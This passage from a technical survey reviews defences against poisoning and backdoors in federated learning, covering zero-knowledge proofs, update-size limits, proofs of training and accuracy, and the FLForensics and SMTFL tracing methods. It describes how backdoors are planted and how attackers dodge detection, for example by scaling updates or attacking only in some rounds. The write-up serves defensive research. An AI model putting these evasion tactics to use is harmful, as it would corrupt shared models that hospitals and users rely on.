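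In newer designs, phones upload encrypted data and the server's trusted hardware does the training. The server also attests to the phone, so that the phone can check what the server will do with its data.

### Checking an update that the server cannot see

The random masks in secure aggregation prevent the server from inspecting individual updates, and an attacker can also use them to corrupt the total. In the earlier example, one client added 37.42 to its update and another subtracted it. If the second client subtracts 47.42 instead, the total is wrong by 10, even if both updates are honest. Limiting the updates therefore does little to protect the total unless the server also checks that the masks cancel.

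Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, solve both problems with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their system works as follows:

1. For each parameter, the client takes the value w from its update, picks a random number r, and sends g^w h^r and g^r, where g and h are public. This is called a commitment. The server can't work out w, and the client can't change it later.
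2. The client proves that every w lies within the permitted range. If the proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the client.
3. The server multiplies the clients' commitments together. Multiplication adds the exponents, so the result contains the sum of all the updates and the sum of all the random numbers.
4. The secure aggregation protocol gives the server the sum of the random numbers. The server checks it against the product of the g^r values, removes it, and recovers the sum of the updates. If the check fails, it abandons the round.

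Limiting an update's overall length takes more work. The client also commits to the square of each value and proves that the squares add up to less than the limit. But the arithmetic wraps around at a large number, like a clock. If it wrapped at 101, the update (10, 1) would have a squared length of 100 + 1 = 101, which counts as 0. The client therefore also has to prove that each value is small.

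The proofs take a lot of computing time and bandwidth. For a model with 262,000 parameters, a powerful client needed 154 seconds to prove that every value was in range, and a weak one needed 477. The server spent about 19 seconds checking each client's proof. Each client uploaded 51 megabytes, 48 times as much as without the protection. Lycklama and colleagues compare this upload to a few minutes of high-definition video.

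Checking a random sample of the parameters cut the powerful client's time to 9 seconds and the server's to 3. The server picks the sample only after the client has committed to its update. If at least 0.5% of the update's parameters break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 will miss all of them less than once in a hundred million times, however large the model is. An attacker that broke the limit in only ten parameters would escape detection about 87% of the time, but Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. Sampling doesn't work for the limit on the update's overall length, because a single unchecked value can make the sum wrap around.

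With sampling, each training round for an image classifier took 131 seconds, compared with 21 under ordinary secure aggregation. For a larger text model, which took much longer to train even without the proofs, they increased the time per round by only about a quarter.

*EIFFeL* (2021) lets the server enforce any check it can write as a program, and removes the updates that fail. Each client splits its update into shares that reveal nothing individually, and the system runs the check on the shares. With 100 clients, 10% of them poisoning, it trained an MNIST classifier to the same accuracy as without an attack and took 2.4 seconds per round. EIFFeL could in principle run many of the comparisons that ordinary defences use. But hiding the updates doesn't help a check detect more, so a mimicry attack that passes a distance test on visible updates would also pass it in EIFFeL.

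### Small updates aimed at rare inputs

Lycklama and colleagues found that limiting the size of updates stopped one serious attack, even when the attacker knew the limit and adapted to it. Without a limit, a single malicious client that the server selected only once could plant a backdoor by multiplying its update by 30 on handwritten digits or by 100 on CIFAR-10.

The recommended limit on an update's length is 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates, because honest updates shrink as training progresses and a fixed limit would become too high. Clients can report the lengths of their own updates, since a minority of false reports can't move the median far. But an attacker whose fake clients made up more than half of those in a round could set the limit.

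The limit worked much less well against an attacker that took part in every round. Lycklama and colleagues tested this with one malicious client among 30 or 40 participants. The client's attempts to make the model misread ordinary sevens or green cars succeeded less than 10% of the time throughout training. But it reached a 50% success rate after 75 rounds with sevens written in the European style, and after 500 rounds with Southwest planes in CIFAR-10.

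Honest clients' updates do little to reverse changes that affect only rare inputs, as in Wang and colleagues' attack. Suppose the size of each update is limited to 1, there are 30 clients, and one parameter matters only for European sevens. The attacker can use its whole update to change that parameter, which moves the average by 1/30 per round, or 2.5 after 75 rounds. If the parameter also mattered for ordinary sevens, honest updates would push it back harder the further it moved.

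The attacker didn't have to forge anything, because clients that trained normally on mislabelled data did at least half as well on the rare inputs as clients that wrote their own updates.

Lycklama and colleagues still consider the limit worthwhile, because the attacker has to take part in round after round. They estimate that this would require controlling more than 1% of the clients, which could be hundreds of thousands of phones in a large system. Needing to take part repeatedly makes it harder to attack a phone keyboard whose operator keeps out fake clients, but not a group of 20 hospitals, where every member takes part in every round anyway.

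### Proving something about the training

George and colleagues extend proofs to cover the data behind an update. Their system, PoCoFL, lets a group of clients agree on a policy, such as a maximum loss for each hospital's model on that hospital's own data. Each hospital then commits to its data and proves that its contribution meets the policy. The server must also prove that it combined the accepted contributions by the agreed rule. An auditor can repeat the checks later without seeing any patient's record. This may matter to hospitals because the EU's AI Act will require protection against data and model poisoning in high-risk systems, from December 2027 or, for regulated products such as medical devices, August 2028.

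In tests with five clients and small images, a client took 80 seconds to produce a proof for the simplest policy and 640 seconds for the most complex. The server needed less than four seconds to check either. Under a model poisoning attack, accuracy after 100 rounds was 49.4% with the policy and 33.1% without it. But the malicious contributions in this test broke the policy, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could do while complying with it.

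A data poisoner may find it easy to comply, because a model trained on planes labelled as trucks has a low loss on that data and so passes a loss test on the attacker's own data. George and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't establish that data is genuine or representative. They suggest that clients register a commitment to their data when they join. This would stop a client from inventing new data for each round, but the client could still register poisoned data at the start.

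A proof of training covers the whole computation instead of one property of the result. Each gradient step adds to the computation needed to produce the proof, and a client may take hundreds of steps in a round. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain* (2023) judged most existing schemes too computationally demanding for deep networks. Its own scheme divides the training into smaller pieces, proves each one, and proves that the output of one piece is the input to the next.

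Proving how well the resulting model performs usually takes less computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), the organisation that sets the task supplies test data, and each client proves its model's accuracy on that data without revealing the model. VerifBFL, a blockchain system from 2025, also requires clients to prove accuracy, and it adds a proof that the server combined the updates correctly. Its proofs are recursive, which generally means that each proof also confirms the one before it, so only the last needs to be checked.

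These two kinds of proof rule out different attacks. A client that has to prove every training step can't submit a made-up update, such as the −5.90 in the ten-client example, unless it finds data that produces that update. A proof of accuracy lets through any update that scores well, including a made-up one. If clients receive the test data to build their proofs, they can also train on it to raise their scores.

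Bouchiha and Blanc object that VerifBFL's proof of accuracy remains vulnerable to hidden changes in a client's local data, such as a backdoor. This seems right, since backdoors also got past AutoDFL's accuracy tests. A proof of every training step would have the same weakness.

Lee and colleagues try to close this gap by extending the proofs to the source of the data. For example, a certified camera could sign each picture, and the client could prove that it trained only on signed pictures. That would exclude generated images and pictures edited after the camera signed them, but not real photographs that show a staged scene or have a wrong label.

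### Tracing an attack after release

If a poisoned model gets past the defenses, the operator can try to find out who poisoned it. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents FLForensics, a method for doing this. The server must save the model and every client's update from some rounds, by default one in ten. Someone must also find an input on which the attack worked, such as a picture that contains the trigger and that the model misclassifies as a bird.

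The server then calculates how much each client contributed to the wrong answer. If x is the input and y the wrong label, client i's influence score is

$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot \Delta_i^t$$

where the sum covers the stored rounds in which the client took part, and α_t is the size of the server's step. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that makes the model less likely to answer "bird". An update that points the opposite way gets a positive score.

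If the server used this score alone, it would also flag honest clients with many pictures of birds, because their updates make the model more likely to predict "bird" for almost any input. The server therefore calculates a second score, s′, from an input without the trigger, such as random pixels labelled "bird". A malicious client tends to have a high s and a low s′, while an honest client with many birds scores high on both.

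FLForensics groups the clients by their two scores and treats every group with a positive average s as suspect. It accuses a suspect group if its ratio of s′ to s is no higher than the ratio for all suspect groups combined. Suppose two suspect groups are the same size, one with averages of s = 10 and s′ = 1, the other with s = 4 and s′ = 6. The overall ratio is 7/14 = 0.5, so the server accuses the first group, whose ratio is 0.1, and clears the second, whose ratio is 1.5.

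Jia and colleagues tested three attacks on five datasets, with a fifth of the clients malicious. FLForensics classified 95% to 100% of clients correctly, and made no mistakes in 11 of the 15 tests. With only the first score, it usually misclassified 10% to 13% of the honest clients as malicious. FLDetector, a defence that flags clients during training if their updates are inconsistent from round to round, did far worse. Against the A Little Is Enough attack, it misclassified every client on three datasets.

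Malicious clients can partly avoid detection by attacking less often. When they attacked in a random fifth of the rounds, 35% of them went undetected, but the backdoor's success rate fell from 68% to 20%. Jia and colleagues see this as a dilemma for the attacker, though a backdoor that works one time in five may be enough for some purposes. An attacker that knew which rounds the server was storing might do better by behaving honestly in those, so the server should probably keep that information secret.

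The rule for accusing groups also has a weakness, because the server accuses somebody whenever any group is suspect, even if nobody is guilty. The overall ratio is an average over the suspect groups, so at least one of them is always at or below it. In two tests where the trigger had almost no effect on the model, FLForensics accused an eighth of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones.

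It therefore matters whether an attack caused the error under investigation. Jia and colleagues adapted the scores to test for this, and correctly recognised 96% of errors caused by an attack and 98% of ordinary ones. But ordinary errors are far more common. If a model gets 1,700 of 10,000 pictures wrong without an attack, mistaking 2% of those errors for attacks would lead to 34 false investigations. The method also doesn't work for attacks that make the model worse at everything, because they don't target a particular input.

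Storage is manageable for small models. The CIFAR-10 tests needed 15 gigabytes to store updates from 100 clients over 150 rounds. For the same number of clients and rounds, a model with 1.2 billion parameters would need about 72,000 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. Secure aggregation is the larger obstacle because it hides the individual client updates that the server needs. Anyone who broke into the server could also use the stored updates to learn about the clients' data.

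*SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces attackers without letting the server see individual updates. Clients form groups of three and combine their gradients before sending them. If a group's total makes the model worse, all three clients get a bad mark. The groups change from round to round, and the server removes clients with too many bad marks. The system also stores each client's encrypted gradients so that it can undo the damage afterwards. The server can decrypt them only if most clients agree.

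SMTFL reportedly located more than 95% of malicious clients and wrongly accused at most 5% of honest ones, but this assumes that attackers poison every round. If 10% of clients are malicious, an honest client has at least one malicious partner, and so gets a bad mark, in 19% of rounds. An attacker that poisons every round gets a bad mark every time. One that poisons one round in five would get a bad mark in about 35% of rounds, which is much harder to distinguish from 19%.

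Both systems produce a list of accounts, and the operator can retrain the model without them. In one test this cut the backdoor's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%. The list is less useful if accounts don't last. Where registration is open, the attacker can come back under new names, or could use each account for only a few rounds so that none builds up a high score. If phones take part anonymously, the server may not be able to link one phone's updates across rounds. A permanent pseudonym like the one Friedman and Resnick propose would be enough to exclude a culprit, but holding someone responsible requires a way to identify the person behind it.

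Even a successful trace may identify the wrong person. If the attacker stole a credential or broke into a phone, the trace leads to the victim. And a hospital that sent mislabelled scans can say, perhaps truthfully, that its doctors made a mistake.

The table compares the checks against the four ways of obtaining false standing and the two kinds of poisoning.

| Check | Many registered identities | Compromised device | Stolen or forged credential | Member turned malicious | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
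|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Limits fakes to one per verified identity | No effect | Works only after cancellation | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Deposit | Raises the cost of each fake | Puts the owner's money at risk | Puts the owner's money at risk | Deters if detection is likely | Deters if detection is likely | Deters if detection is likely |
| Device attestation | Requires a real device for each fake | Detects some altered systems | Blocks use on another computer, unless the device's key leaks | No effect | No effect | Blocks altered apps, but not all malware |
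| Trusted hardware for training | Requires a suitable processor for each fake | Prevents made-up updates | Prevents made-up updates | Prevents made-up updates | No effect | Prevents it, unless the processor's key leaks |
| Zero-knowledge limit on size | Gives each fake its own allowance | Limits each update | Limits each update | Limits each update | Little effect on rare inputs | Stops only oversized updates |
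| Proof of every training step | Raises computing costs | Prevents made-up updates | Prevents made-up updates | Prevents made-up updates | No effect | Prevents it |
| Proof of accuracy | Raises computing costs | Excludes poor models | Excludes poor models | Excludes poor models | Misses backdoors | Misses backdoors |
| FLForensics | Finds the accounts, not who runs them | Leads to the device's owner | Leads to the credential's owner | Identifies the member | Traces targeted attacks | Traces targeted attacks |
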